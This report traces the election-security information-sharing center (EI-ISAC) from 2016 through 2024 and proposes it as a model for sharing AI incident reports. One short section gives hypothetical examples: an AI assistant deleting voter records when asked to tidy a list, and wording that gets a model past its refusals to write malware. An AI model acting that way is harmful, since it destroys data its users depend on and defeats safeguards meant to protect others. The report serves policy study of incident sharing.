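# Election security information-sharing centers as a template for AI incident response

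## What is an information-sharing center, and why did elections get one?

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership organization that lets organizations in one sector, such as banks or power companies, pool reports of threats and receive warnings. The Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC) is the ISAC for U.S. election offices. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, launched it in 2018, two years after Russian hackers probed election systems across the country. CIS ran it with federal money until the government withdrew funding in 2025. Companies and agencies that use artificial intelligence now have a similar problem. A company that sees its AI system misbehave, or catches a customer abusing it, often has information that others need but may have no obvious place to send it, and the EI-ISAC is one model for creating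 such a place.

An ISAC's members own and operate the infrastructure their sector depends on. In elections, they are state election offices and county or town clerks. Each member reports attacks and suspicious activity on its own systems, and analysts at the center compare the reports and send all members warnings with advice on what to do. A nonprofit usually hosts the center, and the members govern it, according to CIS's *Election Security Spotlight*. Governing's *The Feds Cut Funding for Election Cybersecurity. How Will Public Officials Adapt?* reports that members of the CIS centers could also consult security experts and call an operations room at any hour, and that election offices got help with bomb threats and mailings of white powder as well as with hacking. The centers coordinate with one another through the National Council of ISACs, which has 28 member organizations.

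Members join an ISAC by choice and decide what to report, whereas a regulator can demand a report and punish a company that withholds it. The ISAC's analysts try to warn other members while they can still act. They leave pursuing attackers to the police, who may keep a case quiet while gathering evidence for a prosecution. ISAC reports circulate among members under rules on how far each recipient may pass them, unlike entries in a public database, which anyone can read, including attackers. Restricting access is meant to make an election office more willing to admit to a break-in, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check how well the center does its job.

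### The 1998 directive

President Bill Clinton proposed an information sharing and analysis center in *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (May 22, 1998). Power, telephone, banking and transport systems had come to depend on linked computers, and an attack on one could spread to the others. Clinton told federal officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of these systems to create the center, and gave the officials 180 days to find ways to help it start. The owners would decide its design. The directive suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, as a possible model because of its extensive exchanges with people outside the federal government. Under that model, the center would have "non-regulatory and non-law enforcement missions". It would gather baseline statistics on attacks, act as a clearinghouse within and between industries, and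 keep a library of past cases.

In the same directive, Clinton assigned investigation to a separate body, expanding an FBI unit into a National Infrastructure Protection Center staffed with computer crime investigators. It would remove sensitive details from intelligence reports and pass warnings to the private center. Clinton also ordered studies of what was likely to stop companies from sharing, including legal liability, the exposure of trade secrets and the classification of government information.

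The directive describes a single center. Industries instead built one for each sector, starting in 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. Clinton assigned lead federal agencies to other sectors but not to elections.

State governments adopted the idea a few years later. In January 2003, Will Pelgrin, then New York State's chief information security officer, led a meeting in New York City where a handful of security officials from northeastern states discussed the attacks they were seeing, according to Route Fifty's *State and Local Governments' Shared Cyber Defense Is Going to Change* (2017). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) provided a pilot grant the next year, and the group became the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which opened to local governments in 2011. By 2017 its members included every state and more than 1,000 local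 governments, which got its services free because DHS paid for them. As the group grew, attendance at annual meetings rose from 40 or 50 state representatives to about 400 people, and some long-standing members told Route Fifty that the old camaraderie was harder to find.

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) moved to the Center for Internet Security (CIS) in 2010 because it had outgrown New York's state government. CIS had started ten years earlier by writing agreed security settings for common software and equipment, as Tony Sager, one of its executives, recalls in its *20 Years of Creating Confidence in the Connected World* (2020). So when election officials needed their own center, CIS already had an operations room, a federal grant and members in every state.

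The federal partner in most of what follows is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS. The president signed the law creating it from an older DHS directorate on November 16, 2018 (CISA, *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*, 2018). During the 2016 election, the federal side consisted of DHS and the FBI.

### Ten thousand election offices

No national body runs American elections. States typically make the rules, while counties, cities and towns carry them out and bear most of the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State and Local Role in Election Administration*. In about a third of the states, two or more local offices divide the work; for example, one keeps the voter rolls and another runs the polling places. The federal Election Assistance Commission's *Who is in charge of elections in my state?* (2025) puts the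 number of election jurisdictions at more than 10,000. They range in size from a few hundred registered voters to more than 5 million. The commission gives these offices guidance but does not regulate them.

Most of the offices are very small. Of the 10,072 jurisdictions in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most Election Jurisdictions Have Small Populations* (2013), 6,691 had fewer than 5,000 registered voters. More than half of all the jurisdictions were townships in just three states, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin. Many election offices also rely on the local government's IT department to run their computer networks, which mattered a good deal in 2016.

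An attacker can try the same method on every one of these offices, but each office sees only its own network. A clerk who finds a strange burst of traffic cannot tell whether it is a local problem or part of a national campaign. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told members of Congress in his *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026) that for too long there was "little visibility into what was happening beyond state lines". Federal agencies had the expertise, but the local offices had the logs, and the agencies could not simply look for themselves because the law restricts what intelligence agencies may do inside the United States.

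Decentralization also protects elections. Samuel Liles, a DHS analyst, testified to the Senate in 2017 that the variety of voting systems and the many machines kept offline would make it nearly impossible to change a national result unnoticed. Detecting attempted interference was the weak point.

### Illinois and the other states

The fullest public account of those attempts is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), whose first volume covers election infrastructure. The committee found no evidence that anyone changed a vote or manipulated a voting machine, but it cautioned that its insight was limited.

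Intruders got into Illinois's statewide voter registration database on June 23, 2016. They used SQL injection, which means entering database commands into a web form so that the database runs them. They worked slowly at first, and nobody noticed. On July 12, the IT staff saw spikes in the data leaving the server and traced them to rapid, repeated queries on the page where applicants check their registration status. The staff took the website and database offline the next day. The attackers kept hitting the state election board's IP addresses five times a second, day and night, until August 12.

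By then the attackers had accessed up to 200,000 voter records, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The records held names, addresses, dates of birth, partial Social Security numbers, and driver's license or state identification numbers. How much they copied is unknown. They could also have altered or deleted records, but the committee knew of no evidence that they did.

The Illinois board notified the state legislature and attorney general on July 19, and the FBI contacted the board about a week later. On August 15, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson told state election officials from around the country on a conference call that he knew of no specific or credible threat to election systems. Johnson later said he did not think his department knew about Illinois at the time.

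Three days after the call, the FBI sent state technical staff an alert listing internet addresses that the Illinois attackers had used. DHS and the MS-ISAC asked the states to search their logs for the same addresses. The replies, together with traffic records from the MS-ISAC's own sensors, revealed activity in 20 more states, bringing the total to 21. In most of them, the attackers had only scanned systems from outside for weak points. Officials in one state said the scan they found had lasted less than a second.

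The count of 21 states was always uncertain. In three of them, the scanning involved systems less directly connected to elections, and DHS later judged that the Russians had probably scanned all 50 states. DHS relied almost entirely on states to report what they found, so a state that searched its logs poorly, or not at all, could be missed.

In addition to the scanning, Russian military intelligence breached election infrastructure in a second state, which the committee calls State 2. On October 4 a county IT administrator there contacted the FBI about a possible intrusion, and ten days later the FBI sent out the technical details in a new alert. An ISAC exists to turn one member's incident into a warning for others, as this alert did. In December 2017 State 2's top election officials told the committee's staff that there had "never" been an attack on their systems. Counties in that state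 buy and run their own systems, so the officials may have been right about the state's computers but unaware of what had happened in the counties.

### A year's delay

An ISAC for state governments, the MS-ISAC, already existed in 2016, and it helped. In early August it sent one state a list of hostile IP addresses. At about the same time, attackers made some 1,500 SQL injection attempts from a single address, and the state's firewall stopped them. In another state, DHS's only clear sign that the secretary of state's website had been scanned was the state's own report to the MS-ISAC. The government learned the size of the campaign by pooling reports.

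It did much less for the people running the elections. The alerts went to IT departments and did not mention Russia or any other government, so the staff who read them saw a few more suspect addresses among the thousands that constantly probed their networks. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that very few state IT directors told their election officials. In one state, the IT staff received an MS-ISAC notice and did not pass it to anyone else in the state government. State 2's election officials got the August alert six days late, from the National Association of Secretaries of State. Another state sent its logs to the MS-ISAC for analysis and said it never heard back.

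Some of the silence was deliberate. Officials at every level argued over whether to acknowledge the Russian activity publicly, and some feared that a warning would convince voters that voting systems were insecure.

By late September 2016, DHS had concluded that Russian government hackers had potentially targeted networks in 21 states. Many state election officials first learned this from the press or from a Senate hearing on June 21, 2017. At that hearing, Jeanette Manfra, a senior DHS official, testified that the owners of the affected systems had all been aware of the targeting, but she could not say whether election officials in all 21 states were. WGBH's *10 Months After Election Day, Feds Tell States More About Russian Hacking* (2017) reported that an owner could be a private vendor or a local office. Some state officials who had heard nothing issued press releases saying their states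 were not among the 21.

DHS telephoned the states' election officials on September 22, 2017, about a year after it had reached its conclusion. The calls were the first official confirmation for many states, according to Mulvihill's Associated Press report, *Hackers targeted election systems in 21 states, federal government says* (2017). California's secretary of state, Alex Padilla, said the same day that DHS had told his office "for the first time" about scanning of the state's systems, according to the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Alex Padilla Notified by DHS of Unsuccessful Russian Attempt* (2017).

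The case for a separate election center rests on this record. States received technical warnings, but these stopped at the IT department and lacked the context that would have led anyone to pass them on. In January 2017, DHS designated election systems as critical infrastructure over the objections of many state officials. The designation made possible an ISAC whose members would be election offices.

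### Three kinds of AI report

People who want a similar center for AI want it to receive several kinds of information. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds, or nearly did. For example, a county's AI assistant might delete voter records when told to tidy a mailing list. A misuse report is a report that a person used an AI system to do harm or attempt it. For example, an AI company might report that a customer had its model write fake emails from an election office to steal passwords. A model vulnerability is a flaw in an AI model or its safeguards that others could exploit, such as wording that gets a model to write malicious software it would normally refuse to.

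Misuse reports are most like what election offices shared. They involve an attacker who may try another target, so the accounts and addresses the attacker used are worth passing on. The developer (the company that trained the model) can usually fix a model vulnerability, but every deployer (an organization that uses the model in a product or an office) is exposed until it does. Warning too widely before the fix would also inform attackers. An AI incident may involve no attacker. The organization reporting it may be describing its own mistake or its supplier's, which gives it a stronger motive to keep quiet than an election clerk whose website a foreign government has scanned. Could a voluntary membership body, with no power to demand reports or punish anyone, handle all three?

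## How did state officials come to trust a federal partner?

In 2016, state election officials wanted federal help but not federal authority over elections, and many suspected that accepting help would bring federal authority. Jeh Johnson, then the secretary of homeland security, told reporters on August 3 that he might designate election systems as critical infrastructure, a category that already covered 16 sectors, including dams and financial services. He raised the idea again on an August 15 conference call with state officials. In later Senate testimony, Johnson recalled that the response "ranged from neutral to negative" (*Statement of Jeh Charles Johnson*, 2018). Officials told him that elections were the exclusive responsibility of the states and that they did not want a federal takeover.

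Johnson shelved the designation until after the election because he thought it would discourage states from asking for help. By election day, 33 states and 36 cities and counties had used DHS tools to scan for weak points or had asked for advice on fixing them. In a joint letter on September 28, congressional leaders of both parties urged state officials to accept DHS's assistance but, like the states, said they would oppose any attempt to control elections through a designation.

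Johnson went ahead with the critical infrastructure designation on January 6, 2017, two weeks before he left office and a day after a last call with the states. *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (2017) covered polling places and storage facilities as well as voter registration databases and voting machines. The designation put election offices among DHS's priorities for cybersecurity help, "but only for those who request it", and gave DHS no power to regulate or oversee elections. Johnson also expected it to make frank discussion of sensitive vulnerabilities easier.

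### Objections from both parties

The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS), which represents the states' chief election officials, responded three days later. NASS (2017) called the designation "legally and historically unprecedented" and asked why sharing information about threats required it. On February 18 its members passed a resolution against the designation by voice vote, citing the states' constitutional authority over elections and complaining that Johnson had promised a thorough discussion beforehand but left many of their questions unanswered.

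Democrats as well as Republicans objected to the designation. NASS president Denise Merrill, Connecticut's Democratic secretary of state, called on the new administration to rescind it, according to NASS's *States Form Election Cybersecurity Task Force* (2017). She and Connie Lawson, Indiana's Republican secretary of state, also took charge of a task force through which the states would help one another. California's Alex Padilla, another Democrat, welcomed partnerships but said the designation raised "important questions" (*Secretary Padilla Responds to DHS Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure*, 2017). Christy McCormick, a member of the federal Election Assistance Commission, complained that its scope was "vast" and its list of covered facilities open-ended (*Statement by Commissioner Christy McCormick*, 2017).

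NASS's spokeswoman, Kay Stimson, told eWEEK that some members saw federal encroachment, while others were troubled that nobody had put the limits in writing. The second complaint was easier to fix. Election administrators had dozens of practical questions, such as whether DHS could now dictate physical security standards for polling places, according to Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken*. Their only answer was a press release from an official who was about to leave office.

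His successor, John Kelly, told a House committee on February 7 that he intended to keep the designation. NASS passed its resolution eleven days later, so its members were opposing the Trump administration's policy as well as President Obama's.

### Georgia's firewall

In its resolution, NASS also accused DHS of "attempted intrusions" in several states. The best-known accusation came from Brian Kemp, Georgia's Republican secretary of state. Georgia was one of two states that had declined federal help before the election. On December 8, 2016, Kemp wrote to Johnson that someone using a DHS internet address had tried to get through his office's firewall on November 15. He added that his office had never agreed to any DHS scan (The Washington Times, 2016).

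John Roth, DHS's inspector general, opened an inquiry in January into ten alleged scans of Georgia's network (Roth 2017). His investigators examined computer records from DHS and from Kemp's office, interviewed a contractor and re-created what he had done. On November 15 the contractor had used a public database on Kemp's website to check security guards' weapons licenses and copied the results into a spreadsheet. HSToday reported that Roth attributed the traffic that alarmed Georgia to automatic messages between Microsoft programs. WABE's *Federal Review Debunks Georgia Election Hack Accusation* reported that the nine other incidents were also normal use of the public website, and that none involved pages about elections or voters.

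Roth reported this on June 26, 2017, more than seven months after the contractor looked up the licenses. Kemp had rejected an earlier explanation from Johnson but accepted this finding, and it probably mattered to him who was giving the explanation. In a statement that appears in Georgia CEO's *Sec. Kemp Comments on Completion of OIG Investigation into DHS Scans* (2017), he thanked Kelly and President Trump for finding out what happened.

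By 2018 Georgia was using DHS's services, but the same confusion arose again. Kemp's chief information officer approved DHS scans of the state's election websites three months before the November election, in which Kemp was running for governor. His staff later mistook the scans for hacking. Two days before the vote, Kemp's office announced an investigation of the state Democratic Party. ProPublica's *Law Enforcement Files Discredit Brian Kemp's Accusation* draws on state police files showing that the traffic came from DHS. Kemp's press secretary told investigators she had worried that someone was faking DHS addresses.

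### A council with a state and local majority

DHS responded to the fear of a takeover by creating a coordinating council and letting the states help write the rules. During 2017, the associations of secretaries of state and state election directors worked on a charter with DHS, the Election Assistance Commission and local officials, according to a briefing by DHS (2017). The council approved the charter in Atlanta on October 14.

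The *Election Infrastructure Subsector Government Coordinating Council Charter* (2017) gives state and local officials 24 of the council's 27 votes, DHS one, and the Election Assistance Commission two. The FBI and DHS's intelligence office sit on the council without a vote. DHS chairs the five-member executive committee that sets the agenda, but state and local officials hold three of its seats. Members seek consensus and otherwise decide by majority, and a member's vote does not necessarily bind the office that member represents. The council's role is to coordinate, so its majority cannot give DHS orders, but it gave the states a written procedure and a standing place to object, which they had lacked in January.

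The secretaries of state were annoyed when they arrived in Atlanta. DHS had called the 21 states only three weeks earlier, and at least four of those states disputed part of the finding. Lawson, by then NASS's president, told a reporter that she wanted everyone to use the same terminology and follow an agreed chain of communication. "We're cautiously optimistic that things are going to get better," she said in the Washington Examiner's *DHS and top election officials finally meet*.

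The council also recommended that elections have their own information-sharing center and asked CIS to test the idea. The pilot ran from October 2017 to February 2018, when the council voted on the result (Center for Internet Security (2019)). The EI-ISAC opened that month. Federal money paid for it and election offices joined free, which addressed the fear of cost. State and local officials also had a large majority in the vote, so the center would have been hard to describe as a federal imposition.

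### Who gets told

Many officials' strongest grievance was that the government had not kept them informed. Route Fifty's *Sharing Election Threat Info With States Won't Be One-Size-Fits-All* (2017) reported that DHS had sent most of its 2016 alerts through governors' offices, although the officials who run elections are often politically separate from the governor. After the Atlanta meeting, DHS asked the top election officials in all 50 states how they wanted to receive information. Bob Kolasky, who represented DHS in Atlanta, told a National Academies panel that prescribing a single method would be exactly what everyone had asked the department not to do. DHS's *EIS Communiqué* (2018) reported to election offices the following January that the council had set up a working group on information-sharing procedures.

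DHS also set up a security clearance program for election officials. HSToday reported that in February 2018 DHS, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence briefed state officials on what foreign adversaries intended and could do. Paul Lux, the Republican supervisor of elections in Okaloosa County, Florida, later told CNN that classified briefings were "illuminating" and "allowed me to personally connect some dots".

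The secrecy of the 2018 briefings created a new problem, however. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Election Security* (2020) that the briefings did not always include advice officials could act on, and that DHS did not always supply an unclassified version. An election director with a clearance could therefore receive a warning but be unable to discuss it with the IT staff who would have to respond, the reverse of the problem in 2016.

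The rules on breaches took longer to change. When hackers broke into a county's election system, the FBI would tell the county, as the victim, but not necessarily the state. A secretary of state might then certify results without knowing that a county had had a problem (paNOW, *FBI plans to notify states about local election breaches*, 2020). Russian hackers breached voter registration systems in two Florida counties before the 2016 election. Derek Johnson's *Are the FBI's New Breach Notification Rules Enough?* (2020) reports that critics faulted the government for taking three years to notify state officials.

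In January 2020 the FBI said it would brief the state's chief election official at about the same time as the local office. It would still not name victims publicly, leaving that decision to the election officials, according to TribLive. This protected local offices from embarrassment, but when the FBI announced the rule, the public still did not know which two Florida counties the Russians had breached. The rule did not cover private companies, so if hackers broke into a voting equipment supplier, the FBI would not automatically tell the states that used its products (Route Fifty's *FBI to loop states into local election threats* (2020)).

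### Advisers, exercises and money

An offer of help on request was of little use to a small election office unless someone nearby could explain what to request. GAO found that by November 2019, CISA had 24 cybersecurity advisers and 100 physical security advisers around the country. These advisers visited election offices and arranged free services, but they served all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and one adviser might cover a whole state or region.

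CISA's help reached states much more than localities. In 2018 and 2019, it provided continuous scanning for known vulnerabilities to states 40 times and to the thousands of local jurisdictions only 161 times. Local offices took far more of its posters, 1,202 in all. Each poster described a particular office's election systems and the measures that protected them, and officials could show it to voters or lawmakers. This addressed officials' fear of alarming voters. Officials from three states told GAO that CISA's help had let them reassure voters or promote their security work. Assessments later became more common, and Norden counts more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical ones for local jurisdictions in 2023 and 2024.

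Joint exercises let state officials practice with federal staff before an emergency. In August 2018, 44 states and the District of Columbia took part in CISA's first "Tabletop the Vote", a simulation in which officials talk through their response to an attack. The June 2019 exercise drew 47 states. GAO interviewed officials from eight states. Officials from four of them said the exercises had built relationships within their own state, and officials from three said the exercises had built relationships with federal agencies. The exercises also let officials learn who would do what in a crisis and see that federal staff would not take charge.

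Grants from the federal Election Assistance Commission eased state officials' worries about cost. States used the money to replace voting systems and, according to the commission's acting executive director, to improve security.

EI-ISAC membership grew quickly over the same period. All 50 states had joined by around late 2018, according to Votebeat, and the center's director told GAO in November 2019 that all 50 and the District of Columbia were members. Local membership rose from 1,384 at the end of 2018 to 2,267 in November 2019. By August 2020 there were more than 2,700 local members, according to Security Magazine's *Election Infrastructure Government Coordinating Council (GCC) holds summer meeting virtually* (2020). That was only about a quarter of local jurisdictions. Membership is an imperfect measure of trust, since officials in two states told GAO they had encouraged or required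 their local offices to enroll.

### Why officials changed their minds

By late 2019, seven of GAO's eight states were very satisfied with CISA's election work and the eighth was somewhat satisfied. Five said the relationship had improved markedly since early 2017. GAO did not choose these states as a representative sample, and it withheld their names. Most of the officials who have explained on the record why they changed their minds did so after the federal government withdrew its support in 2025, when the earlier years may have looked better by comparison. Because the council, the briefings, the advisers and the free services were all introduced within about two years, nobody can measure what each contributed, though the officials' accounts make some explanations more plausible than others.

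Fear of Russia gave state officials a reason to keep working with DHS, but it does not explain why they started. Johnson was warning states about intrusions in the fall of 2016, and they still rejected the designation. In January 2017 NASS insisted that nobody had hacked "the voting process itself" and that decentralization was the best defense. State officials seem to have become more worried after they began working with DHS. Officials from six states told GAO that CISA's involvement had improved their understanding of the threat, and Lux said much the same of his briefings.

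Merrill, a Democrat who led the opposition to the designation, told Votebeat that states came to accept it during Trump's first term. A change of president might have won over Republicans, and Kemp's praise for Trump and Kelly fits that explanation, but it cannot account for Merrill.

Free services clearly helped the EI-ISAC recruit members. *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (Parks, 2026) reports that membership fell to less than a fifth of its earlier level after the center lost its federal money and began charging. Jocelyn Benson, Michigan's Democratic secretary of state, told Parks that states could never replicate what the federal government had built. But a clerk can sign up for free email alerts without trusting the sender. Price was also not the only obstacle, since officials from three states told GAO that they struggled to fit CISA's services into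 the election calendar.

CIS's role as a nonprofit host probably mattered less than one might expect, because officials warmed to CISA, a federal agency, as well as to the EI-ISAC. Officials from all eight states spoke well of the EI-ISAC's information, and some liked that people without a technical background could understand it. Officials from five states also praised the expertise and availability of CISA's own staff. The two organizations were closely linked, since CISA funded the EI-ISAC and worked with it to analyze data from members' networks. A nonprofit host may matter more when the federal relationship breaks down, because members can then turn to the host instead.

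The remaining explanations are the voluntary arrangement and the people who ran it, which officials tend to mention together. Matt Crane, a Republican county clerk in Colorado in 2017, worried that DHS would go too far. He told Votebeat that Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, and Matt Masterson, its senior election official, won him over by "drawing clear lines in the sand". Crane later worked for CISA as a contractor, so he is not a disinterested witness, but he had changed his mind before he took the job. Merrill also distinguishes help from control. She calls federal help with security "obviously a very positive thing" but regards the Justice Department's more recent demands for states' voter lists as a warning sign.

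Johnson had promised the same limits in August 2016 and again in January 2017, but few officials believed him. DHS (2017) repeated to the Senate that June that participation was voluntary and created no regulatory authority. Officials came to believe the promise after watching DHS keep it through an election or two. Masterson had an advantage because he was chairman of the Election Assistance Commission when the council first met, and many officials already knew him. Representatives of the state associations told GAO that CISA staff kept coming to their conferences, and an official of the Election Center, which represents local election officials, said CISA staff attended every security event the center held.

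State officials' trust in a federal agency depends partly on the people who work there. Gabriel Sterling, a Republican and former chief operating officer of the Georgia secretary of state's office, told Votebeat that he had long been skeptical of CISA, particularly of how it disclosed vulnerabilities. He still speaks well of Krebs and Masterson, who in his view "focused on what they could do well", but he said of the agency since they left, "I have no idea what the goal is."

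## What happened to a report once an election office sent it?

An election clerk who noticed something suspicious could call or email the CIS operations center at any hour. Offices that had not joined the EI-ISAC could also get help with an attack, according to CIS's *EI-ISAC Membership FAQ*. Members could forward suspicious emails to a separate inbox or upload a file to a system that ran it in isolation and recorded what it did. CIS's *Security Resources for Election Offices* describes the EI-ISAC as a single point of contact with the federal government, so a clerk did not have to work out whether CISA or the FBI should handle a problem.

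An analyst judged whether the report described a real attack and how urgent it was. If the office needed more help, CIS's response team examined the office's logs and infected machines. In 2018 the team did this for free for election offices in five states, according to the EI-ISAC's *2018 Year in Review* (2019). Intelligence analysts then looked for the same internet address, email text or malicious program in other members' reports. Some reports were false alarms. Before the 2024 election, a group of activist hackers claimed to have taken an election website offline, but when CIS called the office, staff said they had taken the site down for maintenance (CIS's *2024 General Election Incident Reporting Wrap-up*).

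Other offices needed to know where an attack came from, what it looked like and how to stop it, but rarely who the victim was, so CIS could leave the name out. On Election Day 2018, it passed members' reports to federal officials in anonymized form. E-ISAC, the electricity industry's center, has a written rule that staff remove identifying details and share them only if the organization that reported the incident consents. The drawback is that a secretary of state can't tell from an anonymous warning which county is affected. States depended on the county itself or, after 2020, the FBI for that information.

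### Who could read the warning

The sender of a report can limit its circulation with a color label from the Traffic Light Protocol. CISA's *Information Sharing and Awareness* uses the definitions set by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A red report is only for the people who received it directly. Recipients may share an amber report with colleagues and clients who need it to protect themselves. They may share a green report within a community, such as all election offices, but not on public websites, and they may share a clear report with anyone. The banking industry's center, FS-ISAC, reserves red for information whose misuse could damage someone's privacy, reputation or operations.

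The labels work only if recipients respect them. EI-ISAC members agreed to protect shared information when they joined, but thousands of offices received the center's emails, and reporters obtained some of them. Votebeat (2025) got one from November 2024 through a public records request. The email warned of "another round of bomb threats" against election offices in several states, listed where the messages came from and included instructions for offices that received a threat.

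Unlike the 2016 alerts, that alert was written in plain English for the people running elections. CIS learned to do this during the pilot, when MS-ISAC staff, who were used to writing for IT departments, held weekly calls with participants from seven states and two counties and began adding context and advice for election officials. Most of what the center sent out was routine. Of its 92 publications in 2018, 52 were weekly news summaries, 22 explained a security term or practice, and only ten were alerts about fast-moving threats.

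CIS reported serious or widespread problems to the federal government through staff it had placed there. It had a liaison at DHS's national cybersecurity operations center, and in late October 2018 it added an analyst who specialized in elections. They worked alongside FBI and DHS intelligence staff. DHS also stationed an intelligence officer at CIS's headquarters for more than a month before the election. Once it had a report, CISA could warn other sectors or send help, while the FBI investigated crimes.

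### Albert sensors

An election office cannot report an attack it has not noticed, and in 2016 Illinois's staff took almost three weeks to spot the intruders in their voter database. CIS addressed this problem with the Albert sensor, a device that checks an office's network traffic for signs of known attacks.

The office chooses which part of its network to monitor and sends a copy of that traffic to the Albert sensor, which doesn't slow the network down because it works on the copy. The sensor compares the traffic with about 25,000 "signatures", or patterns that known attacks leave behind, and sends any match to the operations center. An analyst there discards false alarms and alerts the office to the rest. CIS's *How does Albert work?* reports that confirmed alerts are passed on in less than five minutes on average. Each alert identifies the affected computers and the problem, includes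 the related traffic, and recommends a response.

CIS updates the signatures every day, partly from members' reports and its own investigations, according to CIS's *Albert*. If one county reports a malicious program, every sensor in the country can therefore soon be checking for its signature.

The Albert sensors also record which internet addresses communicated and how much data they exchanged, but not what they sent. In Route Fifty's *Protecting election registration sites from cyber intrusions* (2018), Brian Calkin of CIS compared these records to a phone bill. Albert relied on them alone for its first four years, until CIS added signature matching in 2014 because they gave too little detail to identify attacks reliably. CIS keeps the records for six months and, when it learns of a new threat, searches them for earlier signs of it, according to its *About The Albert Sensor* (2023). In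 August 2016, DHS had to ask each state to do that kind of search itself.

By the end of 2018, the election sensors had logged 155 billion records, but CIS had sent members only 3,389 notices that called for action based on them, or about one for every 46 million records. By early 2022, state and local governments had more than 800 sensors, counting those outside elections, which generated over 23,000 alerts a month for analysts to review (CIS's *About the Albert Sensor* (2022)).

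Albert can miss a new kind of attack because no signature exists for it yet. It cannot read encrypted traffic, and it covers only the part of the network where the office installed it. It also cannot block an attack, so the attack continues if nobody at the office acts on the notice. CIS's *Albert Network Monitoring* compares it to a traffic camera, which can record a speeding car but not stop it.

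CIS offered two other tools that do block attacks. The first, malicious-domain blocking, was introduced in August 2020. Before a computer opens a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address. The tool checks each lookup against a list of harmful sites and refuses the ones that match. CIS can see which sites an office's computers tried to reach, and keeps that information for 30 days, but it cannot see what anyone did on those sites. The second, endpoint protection, is software on each computer or server that looks for suspicious behavior and shuts it down. Because it runs on the machine itself, it can catch an attack that arrived in encrypted traffic. It collects information such as login attempts and software versions, but CIS says it has no access to the contents of documents or emails.

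These tools suited small offices better than Albert did. Albert "requires an IT guy to install a piece of equipment", the EI-ISAC's director, Ben Spear, said in StateScoop's *'This is how it was all supposed to work'*, and many town clerks have no IT staff. By the end of the five-month pilot, CIS had sensors working in only five of the seven participating states, even though those states had good reason to hurry.

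By Election Day 2018, Albert sensors protected voter registration data in 45 states and 84 local jurisdictions. DHS Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen said that about 90 percent of voters would vote in a state or jurisdiction with Albert monitoring. That figure is easy to misread because a sensor on a state's voter database covers every voter in the state in one sense, but does not check traffic on the computers in a county clerk's office.

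How much the federal government could learn about state networks from the sensors depended on who paid for them. According to CIS's *Rumor Control*, state and local governments pay for about 80 percent of the sensors, and CIS shares their alerts and traffic records with federal agencies only if the host office agrees. CISA could request the same data from the 20 percent that were federally funded.

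### The Election Day situation room

On election days, members could also report to one another directly in an online meeting that CIS called a situation room. In 2018 CIS ran it on a secure DHS network and checked who was joining. The room opened on 17 primary election days. For the general election, it opened 12 hours a day from October 31 and around the clock from November 4. The 636 participants included officials from 40 states and 120 local election offices, equipment vendors, and staff from 15 fusion centers, where police and other agencies pool information about threats.

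Another 225 federal employees used a separate room, and CIS staff relayed reports between the two rooms without naming the offices involved. CIS also stationed two people with the fusion centers' national association. Having staff in each place helped CIS catch circular reporting, in which one incident looks like several because it was reported through several channels. CIS sent a written summary every four hours.

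About 500 people took part in 2020, including representatives of political parties and social media companies, according to StateScoop's *'No bar' to what election officials shared on Election Day, DHS says*. The companies' role in handling false election claims later became a political liability for the center. Attendance passed 1,000 in 2024.

Members mostly reported ordinary activity. Scanning accounted for half of reports on Election Day 2020 and 26 percent in 2024, and many of the 2024 scans were harmless or routine. Phishing's share fell from 10 percent to 6 percent. Before the 2024 election, members also reported password spraying, in which an attacker tries to guess the passwords of many accounts, sometimes through the systems staff use to log in remotely. Comparing such reports could be reassuring. CISA officials described the hacking attempts on Election Day 2020 as "another Tuesday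 on the internet".

### White powder, September 2024

The center also handled threats that sensors could not detect. In November 2023, someone mailed envelopes of powder to election offices in several states, and four of the envelopes tested positive for fentanyl. In February 2024, CISA, the FBI, the postal inspectors and the Election Assistance Commission issued advice on handling suspicious mail, including how to protect staff from fentanyl, anthrax and ricin (Election Assistance Commission's *CISA, FBI, EAC and USPIS Release Election Mail Handling Procedures* (2024)).

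On Monday, September 16, 2024, similar envelopes reached election offices in at least five states. Officials evacuated offices in Kansas and Wyoming. Late in the afternoon, apparently the same day, CISA alerted the Connecticut secretary of the state's office. Its staff reviewed how to handle hazardous material, made sure they had protective gear, and told the state's fusion center. The next morning they learned that authorities at a postal facility in West Hartford had intercepted an envelope addressed to them, according to the Connecticut Secretary of the State's *Suspicious Envelope Intercepted at USPS Facility in West Hartford*.

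Warnings to other offices included details a mailroom worker could use. CISA sent officials photographs of the envelopes and the handwriting, The Spokesman-Review reported. Bruggeman (2024) reported in *Suspicious mail containing white powder sent to election offices* that a letter to EI-ISAC members said at least some of the packages bore the name "United States Traitor Elimination Army". A package with that return address turned up in a Colorado state mail facility on September 17.

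By that night Bruggeman had counted at least 16 states. North Carolina was not among them, but an official there said the state was already adding precautions because of what had happened elsewhere. Within days, news organizations had counted 23 states, including North Carolina (KVIA). None of the powder tested by September 17 was hazardous, and one sample was flour. The FBI and postal inspectors investigated, but nobody solved the crime. The alerts could not stop envelopes already in the mail, but they gave Connecticut's staff a night to prepare.

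On Election Day that November, the threats came by email. Bomb hoaxes and other threats made up 14 percent of members' reports, compared with 2 percent in 2020. CIS had been briefing police as well as election officials, so many officers knew which addresses were polling places and could recognize a pattern in the threats. John Cohen of CIS told Government Technology in *Partnerships Helped Secure Election Day Against New Threats* (2024) that police also had to plan how people would keep voting while officers searched a building.

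### A flaw in a voting machine

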